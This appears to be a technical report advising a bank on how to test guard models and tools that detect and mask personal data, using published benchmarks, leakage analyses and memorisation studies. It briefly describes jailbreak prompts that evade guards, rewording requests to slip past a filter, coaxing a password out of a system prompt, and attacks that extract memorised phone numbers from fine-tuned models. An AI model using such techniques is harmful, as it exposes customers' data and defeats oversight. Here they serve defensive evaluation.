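Lenin and colleagues also checked 3,107 errors made by an earlier version of their guard. They concluded that the test set's label was wrong in 19.4% of them and followed a different policy from theirs in 18.1%. A guard's maker has an interest in blaming the test, but Hu found a milder sign of the same problem. Two AI models relabelled a sample from six test sets without seeing the original labels. They agreed closely with the originals on five sets and noticeably less on Aegis, where agreement was 0.68 for one model and 0.61 for the other, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Given these labelling problems, a difference of one F1 point between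 two guards is not a reason to prefer either.

### Why the best guard fell from 91.0% to 33.8%

Much of the doubt about published scores comes from one November 2025 test. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) ran ten guards on 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from public collections and 145 newly written. Qwen3Guard 8B did best overall, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Every other guard also did worse on the new prompts, by 6.5 to 45.6 percentage points where figures were published. Two guards sometimes answered the request instead of judging it.

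Young suspects that the public prompts leaked into the guards' training data. A guard trained on a test item and its label can classify that item correctly without having learned to recognise the harm. Such a leak would cast doubt on every score from a public test set.

The fall in accuracy may partly reflect the different mixes of prompts in the two groups. Young measures accuracy as the share of all prompts that a guard judges correctly. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new ones are. A guard that let everything through would score 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones, a fall of 31 points without any leak.

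The mix accounts for nearly the whole decline of Llama Guard 3 8B. Its accuracy fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, but the share of harmful prompts it caught, calculated from Young's figures, fell only from about 22% to about 19%. The mix explains very little of the decline of Qwen3Guard, which caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts but only between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones.

The leak is one possible explanation, and another is that the new prompts were harder. Most of the public prompts are openly harmful requests, while many of the new ones are presented as corporate business or research and avoid alarming words. Some could pass for honest questions. In one of the printed examples, the question is which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information), which a new employee in the bank's security team might well want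 to know. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed almost perfectly, but their agreement does not settle whether a guard should block such a question when it has no information about the sender. Young also acknowledges that he cannot prove a leak, and that by writing the prompts himself he may have favoured styles he expected to work.

Oblakov and colleagues searched their own guard's training data for test items and found at least 27.1% of their Russian set of planted instructions and 21.3% of the prompts in Aegis 2.0. After they removed the exact matches, F1 on the Aegis 2.0 prompts changed from 0.8229 to 0.8230. The largest change in any of their checks was a fall in recall from 0.806 to 0.784. This shows that a large leak can have little effect on scores, but their search could not find translated or disguised copies, and another guard might have memorised more.

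A guard can also overfit a public test set without being trained on any of its items. Lenin and colleagues generated training examples based on the kinds of error their multilingual guard had made on a public test set. Its F1 on that set then rose from 64.9 to 83.1. Some of this gain is presumably real improvement, but measuring how much would require a different test set.

Harder prompts and adaptation to familiar styles seem to explain Qwen3Guard's fall better than memorisation does, although Young's data cannot rule out that test prompts leaked into its training data. Testing this would require new prompts as blunt as the public ones. If Qwen3Guard also caught 90% of those, memorisation would not explain the fall. The bank does not need to wait for that experiment, because its customers' messages are new to the guard either way.

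Young's ranking has the same weakness as his headline figure. Because 65% of his prompts are harmful, a guard can score well by flagging freely, even if it wrongly flags many harmless prompts. The 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 scored 59.9% accuracy and the 8-billion-parameter version 48.4%, and Young suggests that smaller guards may generalise better. But the small version wrongly flagged 35.9% of the harmless prompts, compared with 2.7% for the large one. On the bank's traffic, that would be about 35,700 false alarms a day instead of 2,700.

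Results for Llama Guard 3 8B also vary widely from test to test, so no single figure can be taken as its overall recall. It caught 99% of the harmful prompts in SimpleSafetyTests when Oblakov and colleagues ran that test, 65.5% of the harmful items in Hu's mixture, and about 22% of the harmful prompts in Young's set, most of which are jailbreaks from public collections.

### Rules, jargon and reasoning that general tests leave out

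Most test sets measure how well a model detects text that is harmful in general, but the bank also needs to know whether a text breaks the bank's own rules. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), from ByteDance and the University of Melbourne, tests this with 1,000 conversations and 3,000 written policies of about 21 rules each. A model gets credit only if it names every rule that the conversation violates and no others.

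The policies come in three levels of difficulty:

- At the first level, each rule stands alone. Some of the rules concern the topic of the conversation but do not apply to what happened in it, so a model that only matches topics will name too many.
- At the second level, rules affect each other. An exception can excuse something that another rule forbids, or a special circumstance can require an extra safeguard.
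- The third level keeps this structure but expresses it in invented concepts that the policy itself defines, so that a model cannot fall back on what it already believes about safety.

Zhang and colleagues tested ten leading general models and five guards that accept a written policy. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a general model, did best, naming the exact set of violated rules in 54.0% of cases at the first level, 35.3% at the second and 12.9% at the third.

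As with OpenAI's strict measure for gpt-oss-safeguard, all-or-nothing scoring makes these figures look worse than the guard's accuracy on individual rules. If the 21 rules in each policy were independent, accuracy of about 97% on each rule would produce the first result, and about 91% the third. A bank that only needs to know whether a message breaks any rule could get better results than these. The fall between the levels still matters, because real policies are full of exceptions. For example, a bank's ban on showing one customer's statement to another probably has an exception for a person who holds power of attorney. A bank can make the guard's task easier by writing each exception into the relevant rule and testing both the rule and the exception.

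Guard models can also miss harmful requests that use specialist language. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for ways to hide high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in the value that a lender credits to an asset, to allow for risk, and hiding it can mislead anyone who relies on the valuation. A guard model that doesn't recognise the term has no basis for flagging the request.

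A team from the Korean university KAIST and the bank KakaoBank built a test of 2,275 items from finance, medicine and law, labelled by experts in those fields. The team's own guard, trained on the same three fields, beat WildGuard by up to 8.9% on requests and 15.3% on answers. Because the same team built both the guard and the test, an advantage is to be expected, and its size may not carry over to another bank. A gap in WildGuard's knowledge of these fields is still plausible.

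The bank might not agree with the labels. Choi and colleagues print an example from their data, labelled as harmful, that asks about arbitrage betting, which means placing opposing bets with several bookmakers to lock in a profit. They concede that this isn't always illegal and point to the bookmakers' terms of service, which a bank may not care about.

A guard can have a good average score while ignoring the answers it is supposed to judge. Lenin and colleagues tested an early version of HaloGuard on 332 pairs of answers, each pair responding to the same request, with only one answer becoming harmful partway through. The guard flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9% of pairs, both answers in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the harmless answer, which a guard that misjudged the answers would sometimes do, so it was evidently deciding from the request. It still had an average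 F1 of 72.8 on the six public sets, because harmful requests and harmful answers occur together in most data.

The team trained a second version on paired answers and released a model that averages the weights of the two versions. In an earlier round of the same work, the averaged model detected 47.6% of the harm that began partway through an answer, while the second version alone detected 72.6%. The averaged model had the better F1, 81.0 against 76.3. The model that scores best on the public tests may therefore be the wrong one for an assistant that starts with a harmless explanation of a payment system and ends with instructions for abusing it.

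A model's reasoning before it answers poses a related problem. The model may discuss a fraud at length and then decline to help, so the guard has to distinguish thinking about harm from assisting it. HaloGuard's makers trained it only on final answers and did not test it on reasoning. Qwen3Guard's makers did include reasoning in their tests, as described earlier. A bank that logs its assistant's reasoning or shows it to customers cannot assume that a guard's score on final answers also applies to the reasoning.

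### Harmless messages that guards block

The false positive rate depends on the test as much as the miss rate does. Across the 35 guards that Oblakov and colleagues ran, the median false positive rate was 10.0% on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and 58.3% on the hardest part of OR-Bench, a test designed to expose over-blocking. The HiveTraceLab guard wrongly flagged only 1.6% of plain Russian requests, but 60.7% of the harmless requests in that part of OR-Bench. It also wrongly flagged 92.1% of the harmless Russian answers in RTP-LX, where the median guard did almost as badly.

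The most instructive result comes from Oblakov and colleagues, who set aside 156 Russian conversations before development and used them only once, after finishing the guard. The guard wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless answers on the test set used during development, but 40 of 71 (56.3%) on the reserved set. More than half of those 40 were correct refusals by the assistant. The sample is small, the answers were all continuations of role-play, and the guard saw them without the request, so the 56.3% rate does not predict how often the guard would wrongly flag answers in a bank's application. But a company that tested the guard only on the development set would not have known that the rate could be so much higher on other conversations.

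Banks may be especially exposed to this kind of error. In another of the team's Russian test sets, the guard flagged 37.3% of the harmless answers about non-violent crime, a category that includes financial crime. It could therefore flag a bank's harmless answer to a customer who asks how card fraud works.

The problem is also hard to train away. Lenin and colleagues first tried relabelling 19,033 borderline answers as safe. That halved the false positive rate but lowered recall by 17 points, because the guard began to classify whole topics as safe. They got a better result by pairing each safe answer with a similarly worded harmful one. After they averaged the two models, this second round of training reduced false positives on the six public sets by 38%, and the overall miss rate also fell. On one of the six sets, though, the false positive rate hardly changed.

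### Testing a guard on the bank's own traffic

The bank can run a useful test in a few weeks with two or three employees who know its policy.

1. *Label a random sample of real messages.* Two people should label about 2,000 independently and then discuss their disagreements, which often reveal an unclear rule. The sample gives a good estimate of false alarms: a measured rate of 4.8% would have a margin of about one percentage point either way. It says almost nothing about misses, because only about ten of the 2,000 messages will be harmful.
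2. *Collect harmful examples separately.* Past fraud cases are the best source. Employees can add new requests and answers, including some in the bank's own jargon, some that depend on an exception in the policy and some in which the harm begins late. With 200 harmful examples, a measured miss rate of 34.5% has a margin of about seven points.
3. *Write a harmless counterpart for each harmful example,* with the same topic and similar words. The share of pairs that a guard gets right shows whether it responds to the harm or only to the subject.
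4. *Choose the cut-off on one half of the material and measure on the other.* Pairs should stay together in the split. It is worth locking away a further set until the bank has made its choice, as HiveTraceLab did.
5. *Convert the rates into a day's work.* With its own share of harmful messages in the precision formula, the bank can see how many flags its staff would have to read and how many of them would be right. Requests, answers and emails need separate calculations, since a miss costs more in some than in others.
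6. *Let the guard run for two weeks without blocking anything,* and review a sample of its flags every day. Reviewing messages that it passed is less productive. At the rates for Llama Guard 3, a thousand of them would contain about two harmful ones.

The bank should repeat the test whenever it changes the guard, the policy or the main model. This testing does not cover a customer who keeps rewording a request until the guard lets it through. Covering that case requires a test in which people try to get past the guard this way.

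## How tools find and mask sensitive data

A guard model can rightly pass the ordinary customer's question about a fee, since it breaks no rule, but the bank's log should not contain the card number she pasted into it. Other tools search for such data and mask it. How much they help depends on how the data would otherwise leak.

### How data leaks from the assistant

Sensitive data can leak most simply through the customer's own message, which stays in the log and in every later copy of it. Masking works well here because hardly anyone who reads the log needs the full card number, as long as the tool runs before the bank stores the text.

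The assistant can also retrieve a statement and show it to the wrong person, and masking is a poor remedy for that. Maria Ortiz should be able to see the balance on her statement, and nobody else should. A detector that examines only the text can't tell who is asking, and masking every balance would make the assistant useless. The bank instead needs access control, so that the search runs with the logged-in customer's rights and skips everyone else's files. Access control also protects confidential text that contains no name or number, such as a memo about a branch closure, which the detectors below would leave untouched. It also limits what an outsider can steal by planting an instruction.

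If a developer puts a database password in the system prompt, the bank's standing instructions to the model, a customer may get the model to repeat it. One detector can find the password before launch, and another may catch it in an answer. But it is better to keep the password in the ordinary code that queries the database, since the model only has to request the query.

The last route opens when the bank fine-tunes the model on customer records, because the model can memorise parts of them.

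### What a fine-tuned model memorises

In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) measured how often an email address or phone number must appear in the training data before someone can extract it from the model. They added 800 email addresses and phone numbers to the fine-tuning data of four small models, each appearing between 1 and 50 times. They then gave each model the text that came just before an address or number and checked whether the model produced it.

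A separate run on Gemma 2 2B used the same 50 values at every level of repetition. The model produced none of them after one appearance, 36% after five, 90% after ten and 98% after fifty. Other models needed more repetition. Gemma 3 1B produced 7.7% of its values after 20 appearances and 61.7% after 50. Customer data could easily contain repetition in this range, for example when someone signs ten complaints with the same email address.

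The team also tried differentially private training, which caps how much each example can change the model and adds random noise to every update. It gives a formal guarantee:

P(result with the example) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

Here the result is any possible outcome of training, δ is a very small number, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. At ε = 5, Noor and colleagues recovered none of the values in 9,600 attempts. The cap without noise was unreliable. Gemma 3 1B produced 83.3% of the values that appeared 50 times when trained with only the cap, compared with 61.7% without it.

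The formula's guarantee covers one training example at a time. For an address that appears in 50 examples, the ε in the bound grows to 250, and e^250 is so large that the bound rules nothing out. The formula therefore does not guarantee the zero, which was measured with fairly simple attacks on models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. The protection also lowered accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, from 78.8% to 47.4% for Llama 3.2 1B and from 86.5% to 73.8% for Gemma 2 2B, where guessing gives about 33%.

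A value that appears only once in the bank's fine-tuning data can still be extracted. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) reports an attack that recovered 33.5% of the phone numbers that appeared once in the fine-tuning data of Llama 3.2 1B, and 44.8% for Qwen 2.5 1.5B. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) found that repetition was a poor predictor of how often a name from German hospital reports could be extracted from the model, explaining less than 24% of the variation. Those names appeared only in the training inputs, never in the answers the model was trained to write. A bank that trains its assistant only to sort complaints by topic can therefore still end up with customers' names in the weights.

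If the bank masks sensitive numbers in its records before training, it doesn't have to work out how many times a number can safely be repeated, because the model cannot memorise the masked numbers. Differentially private training can then limit how much the model memorises of any sensitive data the detector missed, if the bank can accept the loss of accuracy. Masking the assistant's answers after training is weaker because the memorised data stays in the weights, and anyone with a copy can try to extract it without going through the bank's checks.

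### Patterns, checksums and named entities

The oldest detectors search for a fixed pattern, such as 12 to 19 digits in a row. Order numbers and payment references fit the same pattern, so a detector for card numbers usually adds the Luhn check, a small calculation that valid card numbers pass.

Take the invented number 4000 1234 5678 9017. Starting from the right, the detector doubles every second digit and subtracts 9 from any result above 9:

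| Digit | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 7 |

The results add up to 60. The sum is a multiple of 10, so the number passes.

About one in ten random numbers also passes the check, so it removes roughly 90% of the false alarms from unrelated digits. But if the customer mistypes one digit, the number always fails, and a card number with 15 of its 16 digits correct stays unmasked in the log. The bank may prefer to mask every long run of digits that follows the word "card", whether or not it passes.

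Names have no checksum, so tools find them with named-entity recognition, in which a model trained on labelled text marks the people, places and organisations in a sentence. Microsoft's free framework Presidio combines this with pattern matching. It has a recogniser for each type of personally identifiable information (PII), and Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio* lists the method behind each one. Presidio finds card numbers with a pattern and a checksum, and dates with a pattern and context, meaning nearby words that make one reading more likely. For names, developers can choose between several language-processing libraries, including spaCy and Stanza.

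Some of the data that matters most to a bank is hard to recognise by its format. Presidio validates US routing numbers, which identify banks, with a checksum, but it has only a pattern for US account numbers, according to a copy of its documentation hosted by Tessl. Developers can add their own recognisers. If a bank's customer numbers always start with the same two letters, a developer can write a pattern for them in a few minutes, and it will probably work better than any general model.

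### Detectors that take the categories as input

A conventional entity model has a fixed set of labels, but a GLiNER model receives the labels as input along with the text, much as some guard models receive the policy. *GLiNER2-PII* (Zaratiana, Lewis and Hurn-Maloney, 2026) describes a 0.3-billion-parameter version for personal data. The developer supplies a text, a list of labels and a cut-off such as 0.5. The model returns every stretch of text that scores above the cut-off for a label, with its position and score.

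This is useful when two kinds of data look alike but need different treatment. The bank wants to mask customers' dates of birth in its logs but keep payment dates, which the fraud team needs. With GLiNER, it can ask for "date_of_birth" and leave out "transaction_date". The company Fastino Labs trained the model on 42 labels, including these two and separate ones for international account numbers, card numbers, expiry dates and security codes.

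Labels can also overlap. A web address may contain an access token, a string that works like a password, and the model can mark both the whole address and the token inside it. The bank can then remove the token and keep the rest of the address for the engineer tracing the fault.

The model can accept a new label and still detect it poorly. Fastino trained the model on only 4,910 texts, all written by a large language model and none checked by human annotators. Zaratiana and colleagues found that it tends to mistake ordinary nouns, companies and products for people, so it could mistake a bank's "Victoria" savings account for a person. The bank would have to test a label of its own, such as "complaint reference", before relying on it.

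### How Privacy Filter labels each token

OpenAI's Privacy Filter, released in April 2026, looks for eight fixed categories of data, listed in its model card (OpenAI, 2026): private persons, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets such as passwords. The model is meant to leave public information alone. A date counts if it identifies a private person, as a date of birth can.

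OpenAI began with a small generative model similar to gpt-oss and replaced its last layer. The new layer scores possible labels for every token in the text in one pass, instead of predicting the next token. The model has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only 50 million for each token, because each layer contains 128 small subnetworks and sends a token through four of them. It can therefore run on a laptop, so the unmasked text doesn't have to leave the machine.

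OpenAI also let the model use the words on both sides of a token. In an example from the model card, "442 222 47571 is my home landline number", the words that identify the number come after it. A model that read only from left to right would have to label the digits before it reached the word "landline".

The labels have to show where each item starts and stops, since otherwise two adjacent names would run together. Each category therefore has four tags: begin, inside, end and single. With one more tag, outside, for everything that is not sensitive, this makes 8 × 4 + 1 = 33 possible tags per token. If each word is one token, a short sentence looks like this:

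| Maria | Elena | Ortiz | paid | Tom | back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| begin | inside | end | outside | single | outside |

All the tags except "outside" also carry the category, here "private person".

The model does not always produce such a tidy result. Suppose that it gives the first three words these (invented) probabilities:

| | Begin | Inside | End | Single | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
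| Maria | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Elena | 0 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Ortiz | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Taking the most likely tag for each word gives begin, outside, end, which is impossible because a name that has begun must continue or end before an outside tag. A program that masked only the words tagged begin or end would leave "Elena" in the text.

Constrained Viterbi decoding chooses the valid tag sequence with the highest overall score. After "begin" or "inside", the next tag must be "inside" or "end" in the same category. After any other tag, the next must be "outside", "begin" or "single". The sequence "begin, inside, end" scores highest, at 0.60 × 0.35 × 0.70 = 0.147. The runner-up, which treats "Maria Elena" and "Ortiz" as two people, scores 0.030. The decoder therefore masks the full name, even though "outside" was the most likely tag for "Elena" on its own.

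With 33 tags, the six-word sentence has about 1.3 billion possible tag sequences. The decoder avoids trying them all by moving through the sentence word by word and keeping, for each tag, only the best valid sequence that ends in it. This takes at most 33 × 33 = 1,089 comparisons per word.

Developers can tune this stage without retraining the model. OpenAI provides six adjustable values for different kinds of step between tags. The decoder adds the relevant value to a sequence's score at each such step, according to *Interface*, Software Mansion's documentation for a library that can run the filter. If the bank lowers the value for moving from "outside" to "outside", long unmasked stretches become less likely, which raises recall but lowers precision.

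Some services return only the raw scores, so users can easily overlook the decoding. Triton AI, a service at the University of California San Diego, warns users that they must turn the scores into masked text themselves, and that taking the top tag for each token can produce inconsistent boundaries.

Changing Privacy Filter's categories is harder than tuning its decoder. The bank cannot configure the model at run time to keep payment dates or look for complaint references; it would have to train the model further on its own labelled examples. GLiNER is more convenient for categories that change often. The bank could also run Presidio's card check alongside either model and mask anything that the check or the model finds, but this would cause more unnecessary masking.

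### What to put in place of the data

Once a detector has found the name and the card number, the application has to replace them. The choice affects both what the model can do with the message and what someone who obtains the masked text can learn:

| Replacement | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| None | I'm Maria Ortiz. Why did you charge £35 to my card 4000 1234 5678 9017? |
| Labels | I'm [PERSON]. Why did you charge £35 to my card [ACCOUNT_NUMBER]? |
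| Stand-ins | I'm Jane Cole. Why did you charge £35 to my card 4000 7316 2094 5582? |
| Encryption and noise | I'm Ruth Amis. Why did you charge £37 to my card 8261 5047 3390 1174? |

Replacing a value, such as a card number, with a label produces the same text whatever the value was, so only the surrounding words can reveal anything about it. This is the strongest protection for an item that the detector finds, and it is enough for most logs. But if a message mentions two people, both become "[PERSON]", and the model can no longer tell who paid whom. Nor can it list all accounts with a balance above £2,000 if the balances have been masked.

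Stand-ins preserve these distinctions. The application gives each value a replacement of the same type, uses that replacement every time the value appears, and stores the pair in a lookup table so that it can restore the original in the answer. Numbered labels such as "[PERSON_1]" work the same way. Randomly chosen stand-ins reveal only the type of data and where a value repeats. The arrangement as a whole has no formal guarantee, though, because anyone who obtains the table can undo all the masking.

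In *Prϵϵmpt*, Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues (2025) object to the table partly because it grows with every sensitive item, each user needs a separate one, and storing it indefinitely may conflict with a customer's right to have data deleted. These objections are strong for a service that must restore texts months later, but much weaker for a chat assistant, which can keep the table in memory for one conversation and then delete it.

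Their own system, Prϵϵmpt, does not use a table. They designed it for people who send prompts to a model someone else runs, and it treats two kinds of data differently.

If only the form of a value matters to the answer, as with names and card numbers, Prϵϵmpt uses format-preserving encryption. For example, it replaces a 16-digit number with another 16-digit number, which the user can turn back into the original with a secret key. Without the key, nobody can feasibly work out the original from its replacement. However, the same card number always gives the same result under one key, so an observer can still notice that it appears twice.

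Encrypting sensitive values reduces a model's usefulness only slightly if the encrypted values keep their original format. GPT-4 correctly answered all 31 questions about facts in a document with format-preserving encryption, but only 22 when ordinary encryption replaced the values with random-looking strings.

If the size of a number matters, as with an age or a salary, Prϵϵmpt adds random noise. Values close to the original are the most likely results. For any two possible originals x and x′, the mechanism satisfies

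P(output from x) ≤ e^(ε × |x − x′|) × P(output from x′)

This guarantee is related to the one for private training, but its strength depends on how far apart the two values are. With ε = 0.5, any output is at most e^1, or about 2.7, times as likely for a customer aged 46 as for one aged 48, so an observer learns little about her exact age. For ages 46 and 26, the limit is e^10, or about 22,000, so her general age group is barely protected. This is deliberate, because the model needs her approximate age to suggest a pension plan. When a message contains several such numbers, ε is divided among them, and each becomes noisier.

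The noise does no harm when only a rough comparison matters. In an example that Roy Chowdhury and colleagues presented at a security conference in February 2026, Adam earns $80,000 and Bob earns $60,000. The model receives "Jane" with $82,744 and "Will" with $58,634 and answers that Jane earns more, and the system then changes "Jane" back to "Adam". The noise affects calculations more. On questions about company finances, GPT-4o's median error was zero with the original figures, 7.8% at ε = 0.5 and 2.4% at ε = 2.

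The system also keeps no record of the noise, so it cannot remove the noise from the answer. Maria would read about a £37 charge she never paid. When the model does not have to calculate with the amounts, a bank could encrypt them instead, as Roy Chowdhury and colleagues did for translation.

None of these guarantees covers a name that the detector misses, which goes to the model unchanged. The mathematics also does not fully support Prϵϵmpt as a combined system. The 2025 paper gives a limit on how much better than guessing an attacker could do at telling two masked prompts apart, but the limit as printed rules nothing out because it is never below 1, the highest advantage possible. The case for the system therefore depends on the separate guarantees for encryption and noise.

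### One message from start to finish

The bank runs its model itself, so it has little reason to hide Maria's name from the model. Reversible masking is still useful, because the logs, and any training examples made from them, contain only the stand-ins. With a lookup table, Maria's question takes this path:

1. The detector finds her name and card number. The application leaves the £35 in place, because the model needs it to identify the charge.
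2. The application pairs Maria with Jane, Ortiz with Cole, and the card number with 4000 7316 2094 5582. This stand-in fails the Luhn check, so it cannot be another customer's card.
3. The model asks to look up the charges on the stand-in card. Ordinary code restores the real number, confirms that the card belongs to the logged-in customer, runs the search and masks the result.
4. The model writes: "Ms Cole, the £35 charge on card 4000 7316 2094 5582 is an overdraft fee." The application logs this version.
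5. The application swaps the values back, and Maria reads: "Ms Ortiz, the £35 charge on card 4000 1234 5678 9017 is an overdraft fee."

The third step needs access control as well as masking. If the code restored any card number without checking who owned it, the malicious customer could enter someone else's number and see that person's charges, even though the log was correctly masked.

The fifth step can fail in small ways. If the model writes "your card ending in 5582", a program that searches for the full stand-in finds nothing to replace, and Maria reads four digits that are not on her card. The bank can prevent this by adding the last four digits to the table as a separate pair. Prϵϵmpt can make the opposite error. It may try to decrypt a number that it never encrypted, such as the bank's own hotline, and give Maria a wrong number to call. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues suggest giving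 the system the original message again at this step, so that it restores only values that appeared in that message.

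## How much sensitive data the masking tools miss

In OpenAI's own test, Privacy Filter has an F1 of 96% on PII-Masking-300k, a public collection of texts with labelled personal data. On REDACT, a newer test, the same model has an F1 of 51.2%. It misses about 2 in 100 sensitive items in OpenAI's test and at least 43 in 100 on REDACT. The two tests differ in their texts, their labels and probably their scoring rules, all of which can change a score a great deal.

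### 51 types of data in 25 languages

Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) generated 13,427 synthetic records for *REDACT*, including emails, chats, support tickets and log entries. They labelled 51 types of sensitive data, from card numbers to trade union membership. Covering every combination of language, format, length and six other features would have taken almost 11 million records, so they instead made sure that nearly every pair of values, such as Hindi and the log-entry format, appears together in at least one record.

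They ran five detectors on 1,000 of the records, 40 in each language:

| | F1, any overlap | F1, exact boundaries | Recall on the most sensitive items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.195 | 0.145 | 7% |
| GLiNER (older multilingual version) | 0.320 | 0.293 | 42% |
| Privacy Filter | 0.512 | 0.171 | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 0.558 | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 0.602 | 77% |

The most sensitive items are mainly those that European data protection law singles out, such as health, religion, sexual orientation and criminal offences, plus dates of birth. Presidio found only 7% of them, which is partly because it relies largely on patterns and information such as a diagnosis has no fixed format. That figure excludes the data that a bank worries about most, because card numbers, account numbers and passwords belong to the middle group. Presidio also found only 2% of partial mentions, such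 as the last four digits of an identity number, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84%.

Some of the misses would not expose sensitive data in a log. Even the lenient score requires the detector to name the right type of data, so an item that is masked but given the wrong label counts as a miss. REDACT labels a full name three times, once as a whole and once for each part, so a detector that marks "Maria Ortiz" as one person may get credit for only one of the three. REDACT also labels placeholders such as "[NAME]", which contain no sensitive data.

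Privacy Filter is at a further disadvantage because Vats and colleagues had to map its eight broad categories onto their 51. It has no category for religion, and much of its recall on the most sensitive items comes from its broad labels for identity and account numbers. Its score falls by two thirds when the boundaries of the marked text must match exactly. The score would fall if the tool marked a whole address where the test expects a street and a city separately, which still masks everything, or if it marked only part of an account number, which leaves digits visible.

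The synthetic text may make the large language models look better than they are, since generated records tend to state a religion or an illness in clear, distinctive words. Vats and colleagues have not yet shown that their ranking holds for real documents. For a bank with English-speaking customers, 51.2% is probably too pessimistic an estimate of Privacy Filter's performance on names and account numbers, but it is a fairer estimate for complaint letters that mention an illness.

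### When people disagree about what to mask

Both F1 scores are calculated against a single correct list of items to mask. Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) did not assume such a list in *REDACTIONBENCH*, for which they labelled 200 documents by hand, including bank statements, medical referrals and server logs. About half were based on real documents. *Mandatory* items, such as passwords, need masking everywhere. Whether *contextual* items need masking depends on the situation. For example, a phone number is harmless in a public directory but not in a medical record.

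Their R-Score rewards a tool for masking mandatory items and lets it either mask or leave contextual ones:

R = C / (N + P + F)

N is the number of mandatory items, and C is the sum, over those items, of the share of each item that the tool masks. P is the penalty for contextual items that the tool masks only in part, and F is the penalty for masking harmless text. Each needless mask adds 1 to F, or 2 if it covers all the text between two labelled items.

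Suppose that a bank employee writes this note:

> Card 4000123456789017, PIN 4821, employer Northgate, wants a refund.

If the card number and the PIN are mandatory and the employer's name is contextual, then N = 2, and five possible maskings score as follows:

| What the tool masks | Calculation | R-Score |
|---|---|---|
| Card number and PIN | 2 / 2 | 1.00 |
| Card number, PIN and "Northgate" | 2 / 2 | 1.00 |
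| Card number, PIN and only "North" | 2 / (2 + 4/9) | 0.82 |
| Card number only | 1 / 2 | 0.50 |
| Card number, PIN, "employer" and "refund" | 2 / (2 + 2) | 0.50 |

Masking all or none of "Northgate" does not affect the score. Masking five of its nine letters adds a penalty of 4/9 of a point to the denominator, because a partly masked name is neither hidden nor left intact.

Brynjólfsson and colleagues scored 35 model entries this way. The best large general model averaged 0.71. Privacy Filter averaged 0.58, higher than every other small specialised detector. It did better on ordinary documents (0.68) than on computer logs (0.23), so a bank should test it separately on its server logs.

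The team also asked 85 people to mask excerpts from the ordinary documents without seeing any labels. They masked 89.4% of the mandatory items and 47.7% of the contextual items, and left 94.1% of the harmless text alone. The R-Score accepts either choice for contextual items, so 47.7% is not an error rate. Participants had no common rule for these items, so some masked nearly all of them and others hardly any, and two randomly chosen participants disagreed on about a third.

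Such items have no single correct masking for a tool to learn. A score based on one list of labels partly measures how well the tool's output matches the preferences of the people who wrote the list. The bank has to decide for itself what to mask. For example, it might keep employers' names in the fraud team's logs but not in training data. It should also have two people label its test texts, because the participants overlooked about one in ten items even among the mandatory ones.

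### The same output under two sets of labels

In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026), both at Cisco, measured how much the choice of labels can matter. They wrote detailed definitions for 12 kinds of identifier and had a language model relabel two public test sets using them. One set comes from AI4Privacy, which also published PII-Masking-300k. Its original labels mark "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as containing a passport number, but the new definition requires some hint of a passport, which this sentence lacks. For five kinds of identifier, including card and passport numbers, 59% to 86% of the texts marked as containing the identifier under either set of labels were marked only under the original one.

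Hsu and Berlin then scored their own detector against both sets of labels. Its recall for US social security numbers was 92.3% under the new labels and 23.7% under the original ones, although the texts and the detector's output were the same. That difference of nearly 69 points is larger than the gap between Privacy Filter's two F1 scores. Different labels alone could therefore produce a gap as large as Privacy Filter's, but nobody has tested whether they did.

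It isn't clear which labels are better. Two AI models reviewed samples of the disagreements in the AI4Privacy set and chose the new labels in 68% and 72% of cases. One disputed text contains a number in the format of a Swiss social security number, with no other clue to what it is, and a bank with Swiss customers would want to mask it.

The labels in PII-Masking-300k are also disputed. According to Hsu and Berlin, OpenAI's model card describes about 10,000 detections that the labels omitted but an AI reviewer judged correct, which would make the 96% too low. Zaratiana and colleagues left the collection out of their tests because several public detectors had trained on part of it, which could make scores too high. They do not name those detectors, so this is not evidence that Privacy Filter was among them.

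### Recall at the same rate of false alarms

Detectors are easier to compare when they all have the same limit on false alarms. Hsu and Berlin adjusted each detector's cut-off on 100,000 real chatbot conversations so that it wrongly reported each kind of identifier in at most 0.1% of them. If the bank received 100,000 similar messages a day, it would get up to 100 false reports of card numbers, up to 100 of phone numbers, and so on.

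At this setting, and under the new labels, Cisco's detector found card numbers in 97.6% of the AI4Privacy texts that contained them. NVIDIA's GLiNER model found them in 68.5%, and Fastino's GLiNER2-PII in 56.8%. Hsu and Berlin could compare Privacy Filter only on email addresses and phone numbers, because its account-number category is broader than theirs. On phone numbers, Privacy Filter did better than Cisco's detector in the AI4Privacy texts (94.8% against 90.4%) but worse on the other test set (86.6% against 99.5%).

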